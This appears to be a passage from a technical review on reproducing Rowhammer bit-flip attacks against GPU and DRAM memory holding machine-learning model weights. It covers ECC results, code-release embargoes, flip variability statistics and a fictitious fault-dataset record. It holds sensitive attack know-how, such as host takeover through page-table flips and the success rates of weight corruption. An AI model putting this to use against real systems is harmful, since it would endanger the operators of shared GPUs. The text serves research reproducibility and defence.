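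GPUThor produces so many flips that some fall close together. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues looked for flips within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data they believe each ECC code protects. Across the 16 banks on four cards, they found 387 pairs, which ECC should detect but not correct, and two triples, which it can miscorrect as if they were single flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples. Because ECC was off, how it would handle these flips is a prediction.

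The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000. With ECC on, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error. In the silent case, three bits flipped together, and ECC treated them as a single flip and changed a fourth bit. The test with ECC off had predicted 53 uncorrectable errors and no silent ones for this card. Testing with ECC on ran longer, at about a day per bank for each data pattern, which may explain some of the excess.

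ECC still stopped nearly all bit flips. Without it, the same card had more than 57,000 in four banks. With ECC on, this attack would most likely crash a running model, because a detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers caused about one such error per hour. A silent change to a weight is much rarer. The whole experiment produced only one silent error, and an attacker would have little choice about which weight it hit.

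The more serious result concerns page tables. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for taking over the computer, and so was the one silent error. After a detected error, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. That was long enough to take over the host computer if its IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. With the IOMMU on, the demonstrated takeover needed the silent error.

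This explains Nvidia's second notice, issued on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the company now advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. On the tested A6000, the combination would still leave the attacker with one usable error, down from 27.

The Next Web misreports the paper's ECC results. It writes that GPUThor takes over computers with each of the four cards while ECC is on, and that the 387 double errors occurred with ECC on. The researchers tested ECC on only one card, and those errors come from the runs without it.

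### What the badges certify

Many computer-science conferences let authors submit their artifacts to a separate group of reviewers, who award badges. The usual ones are:

- **Available:** anyone can obtain the artifact from a public archive.
- **Functional:** the artifact is documented and complete, and the reviewers could run it.
- **Reproduced:** the reviewers used the artifact to obtain the paper's main results.

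GDDRHammer's paper carries the "available" and "functional" badges, which mean that outsiders can get the code and that reviewers could run it. Neither badge means that reviewers found flips on 16 of 17 cards or confirmed the estimate of 129 flips per bank. Checking the card survey would have required a similar collection of cards.

GPUHammer's appendix refers to the USENIX Security conference's badging rules but doesn't name the badges the paper received. The omission matters less because Hu and colleagues' results for 16 other cards are more informative than any badge. Even a "reproduced" badge might mean only that reviewers saw a few of the expected flips on the authors' card. GPUThor cannot meet the requirements for the "available" badge until its code is public.

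A missing badge is weak evidence against a hardware paper. The authors may not have applied, or the reviewers may have had no suitable machine.

### When to release the code

Code that lets others check an attack also helps them carry it out. The GPUThor team reported its findings to Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Nvidia asked the team to keep the work secret until 25 August. The paper then appeared, but as of early October the code is not due until 15 November, the first day of the conference where the team will present the work.

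The GPUHammer team had followed a similar plan. It told Nvidia about the flips on 15 January 2025, made the attack public in July and held back the code until an embargo ended on 12 August.

GPUThor's delay in releasing its code gives owners time to switch on ECC and the IOMMU and to stop strangers from sharing a card. It cannot give Nvidia time for a complete repair, which the researchers say requires new hardware. The delay offers limited protection because the paper explains the method in enough detail that experienced Rowhammer researchers could probably rebuild it. Withholding the code mainly hinders less skilled people and anyone who wants to check the flip counts.

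Researchers have used the released code both to measure improvements and to build faster attacks. Hu and colleagues used GPUHammer's code to compare two methods on the same card, which gave the most reliable measure of their improvement. The GPUThor team took the published code of GPUBreach, an earlier attack from the same laboratory, and replaced its hammering component. This cut the time for a complete takeover on the A6000 from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

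Review can proceed during an embargo. GPUHammer's appendix directed reviewers to an archived copy of the code that would become public only when the embargo ended. Authors can also release the software tests of the model before any hardware details. Delaying the hammering code by a few months to warn owners seems reasonable, provided that reviewers have access in the meantime and the authors release it on schedule.

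### Access to the hardware

Released code is of little use without a suitable card. A researcher can send a desktop computer's memory module to another laboratory, but GPU memory is soldered to the card. The other laboratory therefore needs the whole card, and a workstation model can cost thousands of dollars. There was also no open-source tester for GDDR6 when Lin and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, so they had to do all their hammering through the GPU, with its undocumented address mapping and active defences.

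Each way of getting access limits what a reviewer can check.

| Access | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login to the authors' computer | The same weak cells as in the paper | The authors control the machine |
| Rented card in the cloud | No need to buy a card | The provider controls the settings |
| The reviewer's own card | Full control and an independent test | Different weak cells |

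Remote login is the only one of these that lets a reviewer look for the same eight flips. It cannot show that the result holds for other cards, and a fault in the authors' set-up would also affect the reviewer's results.

Testing can also change the card. With ECC on, each uncorrectable error makes the GPU permanently replace the affected row with a spare at the next reset, and each bank has eight spares. In the GPUThor experiment, the A6000 reported after 18 hours of hammering that a bank had run out of spares. Nvidia treats a card in that state as defective. A second reviewer using the same card could therefore find some of the vulnerable rows no longer in use, unless the first reviewer had prevented the replacements, as the GPUThor team did in most of its tests.

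Lin and colleagues had only the A6000 in their laboratory and rented the other three cards from a cloud provider, which did not let them identify the maker of the memory or switch on ECC. They estimate that with ECC on, the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four, would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes. Testing that estimate requires an A5000 on which the tester is allowed to switch on ECC.

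## Why fault experiments do not repeat exactly

Lin and colleagues warned reviewers of GPUHammer that a rerun on the original card might reproduce only some of its eight flips. One reason was that the test had been shortened, but the results of a full-length test might vary too, because many weak memory cells don't flip every time. A second team also usually has different memory in a different computer, and the model itself can give different answers without any fault. A failed repeat can count against a claim only after these other explanations have been ruled out.

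### Hammering the same memory again

*Mayhem* (Adiletta and Doröz, 2023) reports hammering the same 64 megabytes of DDR3 memory 100 times. In total, 1,667 locations flipped at least once, but only a small portion flipped repeatedly. The paper shows the frequencies as a heat map without counts, so it is unclear how many cells flipped reliably. Flips in DDR4 memory were even less repeatable. The reason may be not only the cells but also the chips' built-in Rowhammer defence, which may not interrupt every pass at the same moment.

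*FP-Rowhammer* gives a more extreme example. The researchers hammered one 2-megabyte stretch of a DDR4 module, restored its data and hammered it again, and the two passes had no flips in common. Of six further passes, two produced no flips and four repeated some flips from the first pass. But this stretch had only about twenty different flips over all eight passes, while the average stretch in the study had 711. Two passes over an average stretch would be very unlikely to have no flips in common.

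How often each cell flips is much more repeatable than any single list of flips. *FP-Rowhammer* compared the two as ways of recognizing a previously tested module. Comparing frequencies over four passes recognized 90 per cent of the modules, while comparing lists of flips recognized 65 per cent. When the second test ran at a lower processor speed, the figures fell to 82 and 20 per cent.

### A threshold that moves

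A row's threshold is the number of times its neighbours must be activated before the first bit in the row flips. In *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025), Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues found that this number changes from one measurement to the next. They used DRAM Bender to test 160 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a stacked memory used in some AI accelerators.

They first measured the threshold of one row in each module or HBM2 chip 100,000 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the threshold changed after only one measurement. They found no pattern that would predict the next value. In one row, the lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements.

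Olgun and colleagues then tested many more rows 1,000 times each, and every row varied under at least one set of conditions. A typical row ranged from 1,740 to 2,040 activations, and the most variable one from 3,242 to 11,498. The cause is unknown, but they suspect tiny defects in the silicon that trap and release electrons at random.

A moving threshold explains why a cell may flip in one attempt and not in the next. Suppose that a row's threshold follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, which is roughly what they found in most of the rows they measured 100,000 times. A test with *h* activations flips the bit whenever the threshold happens to be at or below *h*, so the chance of a flip is

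*P* = Φ((*h* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a typical row in their tests, *σ* was about 3 per cent of *μ*. With a mean of 10,000 activations, this gives:

| Activations in the test | Chance of a flip in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 9,300 | 1% |
| 9,750 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,500 | 95% |

Increasing the number of activations by 13 per cent turns a rare flip into a nearly certain one. Two laboratories that hammer at slightly different speeds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same cell flips.

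The variation also affects which cells a flip profile includes. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) measured each of nearly 318,000 rows in 212 DDR4 chips 1,000 times. One row was the weakest of those tested in its bank in 498 measurements but ranked 213th in another.

In a separate test, *DiscoRD* hammered every row 1,000 times, each time with the same number of activations, chosen so that about a tenth of the rows would flip. In one Micron module, the first pass missed 48.1 per cent of the flip locations. In two example modules, each pass near the end still found one or two new locations. However, the number of flips per pass changed little in any module. A single pass can therefore give a good estimate of how many bits flip but miss nearly half of the locations where they can flip.

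*HARE* (Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a search for the lowest threshold among 3,000 rows. In one module, that threshold appeared only in the 1,539th of 2,000 rounds. All three threshold studies come from the SAFARI group and use its own tester. But Mayhem and *FP-Rowhammer* found that flips came and went on ordinary computers too, so the tester is unlikely to be the cause.

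### Differences between set-ups

Whether a test flips any bits can depend on who made the memory. *FP-Rowhammer* needed 11 hammering patterns to flip bits in all 98 of its modules, which came from two manufacturers. Patterns that worked on one manufacturer's modules produced no flips on the other's. An older pattern-finding program had found no patterns for these modules in two weeks, but the newer tool Blacksmith found some. A team that runs released attack code on another brand of memory may therefore see no flips even if the original claim is true.

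Bit flips also depend on the stored data. For *DiscoRD*, Olgun and colleagues filled the tested rows with zeros, so they recorded only flips from 0 to 1. Their 2025 study used four data patterns, and the pattern that made thresholds hardest to measure differed between manufacturers. In an attack on a model, the stored data are the weights and whatever lies in the neighbouring rows. A cell that flips when one model is loaded may therefore be less likely to flip with another, even if the bit to be changed is the same.

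Olgun and colleagues found no consistent trend with temperature across chips. In one type of Micron chip, a single measurement overestimated the lowest threshold of the median row by 6 per cent on average at 50 °C and 7 per cent at 80 °C. For the most variable row, the figures were 22 and 29 per cent.

The apparently much larger effect in *DiscoRD* comes from a model of how often errors would defeat ECC. For one Micron module, the model predicted such errors 12 times as often at 80 °C as at 50 °C, but none at 65 °C. The zero at 65 °C probably reflects the method. The model uses the largest number of flips seen in any one pass, which was never above five in the main tests, and predicts no such errors if that number is one, so one extra flip can change the prediction greatly.

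Processor speed had the largest measured effect. *FP-Rowhammer* reports that lowering it from 3,600 to 2,800 megahertz reduced the number of flips about a hundredfold. A slower processor probably activates each row fewer times before the next refresh, and even a small reduction can leave too few activations to flip many cells. Many computers change their speed automatically with the workload, so an experimenter who doesn't fix the speed may get different results from one run to the next. Background programs were less of a problem. With a word processor open or a video playing, the researchers still recognized all ten modules they tested.

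Refresh settings make results from testers and ordinary computers hard to compare. The three SAFARI studies switched refresh off, which also disabled the chips' built-in defences, so a second team that leaves refresh on may see no bit flips in the same rows.

Removing a module from its slot can also change which bits flip. *FP-Rowhammer* tested six identical modules before and after removing and reinserting them, and only half could still be recognized by their flips. Rebooting alone made no difference. Six modules is a small sample, but all 98 modules in the study also became much harder to recognize over periods of two and four weeks, during which the researchers had to keep swapping them between computers. The researchers suspect that slight changes in how a module sits in its slot alter its electrical behaviour. If so, a module sent to another laboratory may not produce the same flips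 there.

The same researchers left ten other modules in place, tested them daily for ten days, and saw no sign of decline. Ten days is far too short to measure ageing, and none of these experiments ran for years.

Finally, the model's data must land on the weak cell. Adiletta and Doröz placed their target where they intended in about 30 per cent of attempts. If the cell then flips 20 per cent of the time, the attack works in 6 per cent of attempts. On a graphics card, the driver helps to decide where data goes, so a driver update could change the placement rate. None of these studies measured the driver's effect.

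### Keeping the golden run stable

An open-weight model is easier to control than a memory chip, but its fault-free output can also vary. One obvious cause is random sampling. Rounding is harder to control because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers, so

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

In the first sum, each 1 is lost to rounding. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller in practice but doesn't eliminate them.

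A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds the parts together. The program that does this, called a kernel, may split the same sum differently when the batch size changes. Another software version or type of GPU may use a different kernel. Some kernels add the parts in whatever order they finish, so two apparently identical runs can differ. These differences matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable, as do the differences between serving programs.

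As Yamamoto and Matsuura's regrouped batches showed, such variation can change almost as many answers as a bit flip. An experimenter can make the golden run more stable as follows:

1. Take the most probable token at every step. A fixed random seed is less reliable, because a small change in the probabilities can still change the token drawn.
2. Keep the same model file, software versions, driver and type of GPU. Pape and colleagues' comparison shows how much a different serving program alone can change the score.
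3. Send the same requests in the same batches, or send them one at a time.
4. Use kernels that always add in the same order. Batch-invariant kernels also give each request the same result whatever else is in the batch, though they may be slower.
5. Start every run with the KV cache in the same state.
6. Repeat the fault-free run several times, both before and after the faulty runs.

If the fault-free answers still vary, the experimenter should compare error rates instead of individual texts. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's results on MMLU-Pro, regrouping spoiled 1.5 per cent of correct answers and a flip spoiled 3.8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, an experiment needs about 760 initially correct answers in each group, assuming the answers are independent. With only 100 in each group, it would usually miss the difference.

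### How many attempts are enough

If a bit flips with probability *p* in each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it flip at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance, the experimenter needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up.

| Chance of a flip per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 6% | 49 |
| 1% | 299 |

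By the same reasoning, if a bit doesn't flip in *n* independent attempts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its flip rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 100 attempts without a flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after ten, as high as 26 per cent. The same limit applies to mismatches in golden runs. Yamamoto and Matsuura's 60 fault-free trials all matched their baselines, but the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

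Some real attacks succeed so rarely that a short rerun would probably produce no successes. Adiletta and Doröz attacked sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights, and succeeded 11 times in 5,334 attempts, or about 0.2 per cent. A second team with the same success rate would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts. It would need about 1,450 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

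The formula assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for repeated tests of one row on a tester at a steady temperature, since Olgun and colleagues found no pattern in successive thresholds. But 100 attempts in one session share the same slot, temperature and perhaps memory placement. If installing the module has made a cell harder to flip, all 100 may fail for that reason. Five sessions of 20 attempts, with the module reinstalled each time, would better show whether the flip still occurs after reinstallation.

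The way researchers choose cells can make the original result look too reliable. If a module has 1,000 cells that each have a 50 per cent chance of flipping in any pass, about 31 of them will flip in all five of five passes by chance. A team that selects these cells and reports their flip rate from the same passes will report 100 per cent, but a second team that tests them will find a rate near 50 per cent. The first team can avoid this by choosing cells from one set of passes and measuring their flip rates in another.

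Attacks that need several bit flips are even harder to repeat. If ten bits each flip in 90 per cent of attempts, all ten flip together only 35 per cent of the time. An attacker may be able to raise that rate by retrying the bits that did not flip, since the others normally stay flipped. Researchers should therefore state whether a success rate is for one attempt or includes retries.

### What a failed repeat can refute

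A failed repeat counts most against a claim about the model. If a second team uses software to flip the bit that the paper names, accuracy stays the same and the golden run is stable, then either the claim is wrong or the paper misdescribed the bit or the test.

How much a failed repeat counts against a hardware claim depends on what the original team claimed. Suppose a paper reports a cell that flips in 20 per cent of attempts, and a second team borrows the module and sees no flips in that cell in 100 independent attempts. At the reported rate, the chance of seeing no flips is about two in ten billion. The rate is therefore wrong for the second team's set-up, but the cell may still have flipped as reported in the first team's computer, especially if the module has since moved to another slot. Flips in other cells of the same module would be a positive control and strengthen the second team's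 case.

A partial success can also refute a reported success rate. If a paper reports that an attack works 90 per cent of the time and an independent team succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the team has confirmed that the attack is possible. But at the reported rate, the chance of 10 or fewer successes is about seven in a million, so 90 per cent can't be right for the second team's set-up.

A claim that some cards of a type are vulnerable is very hard to refute by testing another card. Hu and colleagues found no flips on one of their 17 A6000 cards, and anyone who tested only that card would have wrongly concluded that the type was not vulnerable. To undermine the original claim, critics would have to show that the first team made a mistake, such as counting errors that had another cause.

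Claims that memory is safe are much easier to refute, since one flip is enough. Olgun and colleagues measured the thresholds of 50 rows in each module five times. They then hammered each row 10,000 times, each time with 10 per cent fewer activations than its lowest measured threshold. In one row, five different cells flipped at least once.

Bostancı and colleagues simulated a defence that relies on a single profile and refreshes the neighbours of a heavily used row just before its activations reach the lowest threshold in that profile. In more than 99.9 per cent of a million simulated memory banks, at least two bits flipped in the same ECC-protected word, which was more than the ECC could correct. This took 8.5 minutes on average. The simulation is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that thresholds only fall below the measured values and that an attacker hammers without pause. When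 the defence acted at half of the measured threshold, the failure rate fell to 0.5 per cent.

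## What a fault dataset must record

When a second team can't repeat a result, it has to work out how its experiment differed from the first. It can do that only if the first team kept a detailed record of every attempt to cause a fault, including failed ones.

### The model and its software

A fault dataset should record each model's revision and a hash of its weights file, as well as its name. Huang and colleagues give the Hugging Face name of each model they tested, but the owner of a Hugging Face page can replace the files behind it. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. It changes if even one bit of the file changes, so researchers can also use it to check that their clean copy has no flipped bits. The dataset should also record the number format and quantization settings, because bit 7 is the lowest exponent bit in BF16 but the sign bit in INT8.

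Researchers who use their own models have to release the weights. *Research Artifact for Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025) accompanies a study of bit flips in models compiled into stand-alone programs. The researchers put their code on GitHub but kept nearly 100 gigabytes of weights, compiled programs and results on an internal server, so outsiders had to ask for access. Without those files, an outsider would have to recompile the models, and another compiler version might arrange the bits differently.

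The software entry should give exact versions of the framework, the serving program, the driver and the kernels, along with settings such as the batch size. Bolchini and colleagues suspect that different GPU drivers contributed to the small differences between their PyTorch and TensorFlow results. They name the processors and graphics cards they used but not the driver versions, so readers can't test that suspicion.

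A fault dataset must record the exact driver version used, not just a minimum. In their artifact appendix, Lin and colleagues ask for Nvidia driver 545.23.08 or later. The code's README, or instructions file, lists 545.23.08 as the version they used (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPU-RowHammer*). A later driver might place data elsewhere in memory, so a reviewer who follows only the appendix could miss the known bit flips.

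### The machine

The hardware entry should identify the memory as well as the computer or graphics card. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers publish the manufacturing data of their memory modules, document wear, and test each module before the experiment. The test matters because a module that is already failing may produce errors unrelated to hammering. The paper also recommends distinguishing attacks under real-world conditions from theoretical ones. A record can do this by stating the firmware version and whether ECC, refresh and the built-in Rowhammer protection were on.

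GPUHammer's README describes the vulnerable A6000 system down to the compiler version but omits the memory maker and the temperature. On their project website, Lin and colleagues suggest that either may explain why their RTX 3080 produced no flips. Someone whose A6000 produces no flips therefore can't use the README to check either explanation.

Clock speeds and temperatures should be measured during the attempt. Lin and colleagues warn in the README that their program always prints the card's maximum clock rate, so its saved output does not show how fast the card was running.

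### The fault

For each fault, a dataset must record the tensor, the element, the bit and the direction of the flip. It must also record the time, the duration, and whether the flip was intended or collateral. The position is easy to misread because numbering conventions differ between software.

Li and colleagues report that ONEFLIP's released example is a flip at position (58, 6) in the last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18. PyTorch stores that layer with one row per class, so it has no row 58. The first number must therefore be the column and the second the row, the reverse of PyTorch's order. Reading the position in PyTorch's order would cause an error here, but in a square matrix it would silently change the wrong weight.

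The top exponent bit of an FP16 number is bit 14, counting from 0 at the right, but the GPUHammer README lists it as bit 6 of the second byte. cad-polito-it's documentation for the convolutional suite's injector gives a bit number without stating where the count starts. In one example, flipping bit 5 changed no scores for any of 10,000 images. The count almost certainly starts from the right, because bit 5 of an FP32 number counted from the left is an exponent bit, and flipping it would change the weight 256-fold.

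Layer names can also differ between frameworks. Bolchini and colleagues needed a script to rename the layers in their fault lists before they could use the lists in TensorFlow. TensorFlow also stores the dimensions of a convolution weight in a different order from the original framework. Recording the weight's bits before and after the flip catches most lookup mistakes, because the wrong weight will usually hold different bits.

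*Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* explains that some memory cells store a 1 as charge and others store it as the absence of charge, so a flip from 1 to 0 does not always mean that the cell lost charge. Only the change in the bit's value affects the model, but a researcher who wants to explain the flip also needs to know how the cell stores a 1.

### Attempts and scores

A success rate is calculated from all attempts, so the dataset must record every attempt, including those that fail. The suite's injector does this well for software faults, writing one row for each combination of fault and image, with a code that marks the outcome as masked, non-critical or SDC-1. That can produce many millions of rows, so the injector can also write a summary with one row per fault. A hardware dataset would need two more codes, one for attempts that flipped no bits and one for crashes.

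The evaluation entry should include the exact prompts, since Huang and colleagues adjusted theirs for each model and task. It should also include the decoding settings, any random seed and the scoring code. When Huang and colleagues tested Phi on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, bit flips after the first token moved accuracy by about a tenth of a point, although only the first token determines the answer. They attribute the change to the program that extracts answers from the text.

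The fault-free outputs show whether the test could have detected damage. On XCOPA, a two-choice test that includes less widely spoken languages, DeepSeek scored 54.3 per cent without faults, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so a bit flip that leaves its score unchanged may still be harmful.

### From a memory cell to a weight

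The most difficult thing to record is which memory cell held which weight when the bit flipped. Five descriptions of the same bit have to agree:

1. The cell's place in the hardware: channel, module, rank, bank, row and column.
2. The physical address, which the memory controller translates into that place.
3. The virtual address, which the program uses. The page table links it to a physical address.
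4. The distance from the start of the tensor.
5. The element of the tensor and the bit within it.

The last step is simple arithmetic if the tensor occupies one continuous range of virtual addresses. Suppose that it starts at address *a*₀, that each element takes up *b* bytes, and that bit *k* of the byte at address *a* flips. On a computer that stores the lowest byte of a number first, as nearly all do, the element and the bit within it are

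*i* = ⌊(*a* − *a*₀) / *b*⌋ and *p* = 8 × ((*a* − *a*₀) mod *b*) + *k*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder. Quantized formats that pack several weights together need their own formula.

The earlier steps are harder. The page table can change every time the program starts, so researchers must save the relevant part of it during the attempt. They must also work out how addresses map to rows, which is often undocumented. This is harder still on Nvidia's graphics cards, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, hide physical addresses from ordinary programs.

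Lin and colleagues recorded each flip by its distance from the start of a large block of memory. The driver put the block in the same physical place each time, so they can use the distance to find a weak cell again on their own machine. But the distance doesn't give the cell's location in the chip, and with another driver it might lead to a different cell.

Reading the weights back after the attempt and comparing them with the original file shows which weight changed, without using any addresses. If the address calculation leads to the same weight and bit, both results are probably right; otherwise, one of the mappings is wrong or something else changed the weight.

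A fault dataset must link each altered weight to the memory cell that flipped. If it records only the weight, other teams can repeat the effect in software, but they can't look for the cell again or tell whether two altered weights came from two weak cells or from the same cell on different occasions. With only the cell, they can simulate what might happen to a model but can't find out what did happen. If a run produces eight flips and the model fails, separate lists of cells and weights don't show which flip was responsible.

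### A fictitious record

The following record is invented, including the model, computer and memory module. Its address mapping is much more regular than a real one to keep the example simple.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Number 41 of 100 |
| Model | Example-1B, revision 3, with the hash of the weights file |
| Number format | BF16, not quantized |
| Software | Example OS 5.2, ExampleServe 1.4, memory driver 2.2, kernels with a fixed order of addition |
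| Serving settings | One request at a time, empty cache at the start |
| Computer | Example desktop, firmware 2.07, model in main memory |
| Memory module | 8 gigabytes of DDR4, with maker, part number and production week; 12 hours of earlier hammering |
| Memory state | No ECC, refresh every 64 milliseconds, built-in protection on |
| Measured conditions | Memory clock 1,333 megahertz, module at 48 °C |
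| Access pattern | Withheld, with a hash for later checking |
| Cell | Channel 0, rank 0, bank 3, row 53,626, column 592, bit 25 |
| Physical address | Byte 7,028,896,387, bit 1 |
| Address mapping | 131,072 bytes per row number, 8,192 per bank, 8 per column |
| Page table | Page 6,000 of the tensor was in physical page 1,716,039 |
| Place in the tensor | Byte 24,576,643, bit 1 |
| Weight | Layer 12, down_proj, row 1,500, column 321; the matrix has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns |
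| Bit and direction | Bit 9, from 0 to 1, intended |
| Bits before | 0 01111001 0000000 (0.015625) |
| Bits after | 0 01111101 0000000 (0.25) |
| Time and duration | Before the first question, until the model was reloaded |
| Collateral flips | One: same matrix, row 1,500, column 1,777, bit 2, from 1 to 0 |
| All 100 attempts | Intended flip in 37, no flip in 58, crash in 5 |
| Inputs | 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with the exact prompts |
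| Decoding | Most probable token at every step, no random seed |
| Fault-free result | 612 correct in each of five runs, all answers saved |
| Faulty result | 548 correct, all answers saved |
| Same two flips in software | 548 correct, every answer identical |
| Scoring | Program and version number |

(All numbering of rows, columns, pages, bytes and bits starts at 0, and bits count from the right.)

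A reader can check this record by hand. Dividing the physical address by 131,072 gives row 53,626, with a remainder of 29,315 bytes. Dividing that remainder by 8,192 gives bank 3, with 4,739 bytes left over, which is column 592, byte 3. Bit 1 of that byte is bit 25 of the column. In the tensor, byte 24,576,643 is the second byte of element 12,288,321, which is at row 1,500, column 321. Pages hold 4,096 bytes, and both addresses fall on byte 643 of their page, as they must if they refer to the same memory.

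Removing a field makes at least one such check impossible:

| Removed | What nobody can check any more |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Whether a second team has exactly the same model |
| Bits before and after | Whether the row and column numbers point to the right weight |
| Page table entry | Whether this cell changed this weight |
| Collateral flip | Whether the intended flip alone caused the loss of 64 correct answers |
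| Failed attempts and crashes | Whether the success rate is really 37 per cent |
| Refresh setting, clock and temperature | Whether a failed repeat used the same conditions |
| Fault-free answers | Whether 548 is lower than usual |
| Scoring program | Whether the lost answers were wrong or only in an unexpected format |

The software repeat is a valuable part of the record because a different score from the same two flips would have meant that something else changed during the hardware attempt, perhaps a bit outside the weights that flipped without the team noticing.

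### What five releases contain

The table compares the convolutional suite, LLMFI, ONEFLIP, GPUHammer and Hammertime, the public collection of flip profiles. It is based on the releases' papers, appendices and instruction files, except for the LLMFI column, which is based on the paper alone. "Not described" means that these documents don't mention the item, although the released files may contain it.

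| | Suite | LLMFI | ONEFLIP | GPUHammer | Hammertime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights | Names of public models | Clean and altered weights | Five image classifiers, versions not described | None |
| Software | Exact package versions | PyTorch, Transformers and CUDA versions | List of package versions | Driver, CUDA and compiler versions | Profiling tools |
| Hardware | Graphics cards | Graphics card | Graphics card | Card, processor, clocks, ECC off | One profile per system |
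| Place in the model | Layer, weight, bit | Set by the user or random | Weight and bit | Not described | None |
| Place in memory | None | None | None | Distance from the start of a block | Channel, module, rank, bank, row, column |
| Direction | Not described | Not described | Bits before and after | Yes | Yes |
| Results | Every fault on every image | Average scores | Only variants that pass a threshold | Sample outputs of all experiments | Flips only |

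None of the five records which weight a particular memory cell held. GPUHammer comes closest, because Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the weights of running classifiers. Their README describes a table of flips and separate files with the accuracy after each attack, but no file identifying the altered weight. Adding the weight's name and its bits before and after the flip would let others reproduce the damage in software on any computer.

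The most useful addition to LLMFI would be a list of the faults that Huang and colleagues drew at random. Each fault would need only one line, giving its tensor, element, bit and generation step. Another team could then inject the same faults instead of drawing a new sample, and any remaining difference in results would have to come from the software, the hardware or a mistake.

The suite already publishes such lists, and its injector's documentation specifies exact versions of eight Python packages, including PyTorch 2.1.2. But the injector's GitHub repository had no numbered releases when a software index last copied its details, so a paper that uses the injector should name the exact commit. That would take one line, whereas rerunning the suite's experiments would take about 38 days of computing.

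### Using general metadata standards

Researchers can record some of this in an existing format. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer in prose. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, how others may use it, and who maintains it. A datasheet is a good place to explain why the team discarded some attempts or moved a module to another slot, but its prose is of little use to a program that has to inject 16,000 faults.

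Croissant, a machine-readable format released by the industry consortium MLCommons in 2024, describes a dataset's files, their hashes and licence, and the name and type of each column. It can also link rows in different tables. A fault dataset could use three linked tables for attempts, flips and test answers. An attempt with two flips would have one row in the attempts table and two in the flips table, and a failed attempt would still have a row in the attempts table.

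Croissant has no standard terms for ECC state, flip direction or collateral flips. It can specify that a column named "bit" contains whole numbers, but a program can't determine from that whether the bits are numbered from the left or the right. Research groups would have to agree on a small shared vocabulary, and they could start from the fields in the fictitious record.

General descriptions can also leave out what makes a dataset useful. The catalogue entry for the convolutional suite, by Bosio and colleagues, has fields for whether the data are personal or concern children, but it doesn't mention faults. It describes the suite as a collection for comparing the performance of models, so someone searching the catalogue for fault data could easily overlook it.

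### What researchers could withhold

The access pattern is the field with the strongest case for withholding, because it could help someone flip bits on other machines of the same type. Without it, outsiders can still test the effect on the model and check the record's arithmetic, but they can't test the hardware claim with the same method.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the positions of damaging bits in an open-weight model. Withholding them prevents the most direct check of the claim about the model, and offers limited protection if the search method is public, since a search like Guo and colleagues' takes only minutes. A compromise is to publish the positions for a small research model and show those for widely used models only to reviewers. Outsiders could then verify the method but would have to trust the reviewers about the widely used models.

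To avoid exposing the tested machine, a team can replace each weak cell's row number with a random label and keep its position within the page. Others can still see whether the same cell flipped repeatedly and estimate how often a suitable cell occurs, but they cannot check which rows were neighbours or find the cell on the original module. The team can also give the module's production week instead of its serial number, although nobody could then confirm that a borrowed module is the original one.

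Teams may also want to withhold prompts that make a damaged model produce harmful text, but doing so can hide serious mistakes. Readers could spot the leading question in Yan and colleagues' example only because the paper printed it.

If a team withholds a field, it can publish a hash of the field now. When it releases the field, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the field has not changed. For short entries, the team must add a long random number before hashing and reveal it along with the field. Otherwise an attacker could recover the entry by hashing every possible value. For example, an eight-billion-weight BF16 model has only 128 billion bit positions, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second, so searching them all would take at most a few minutes.
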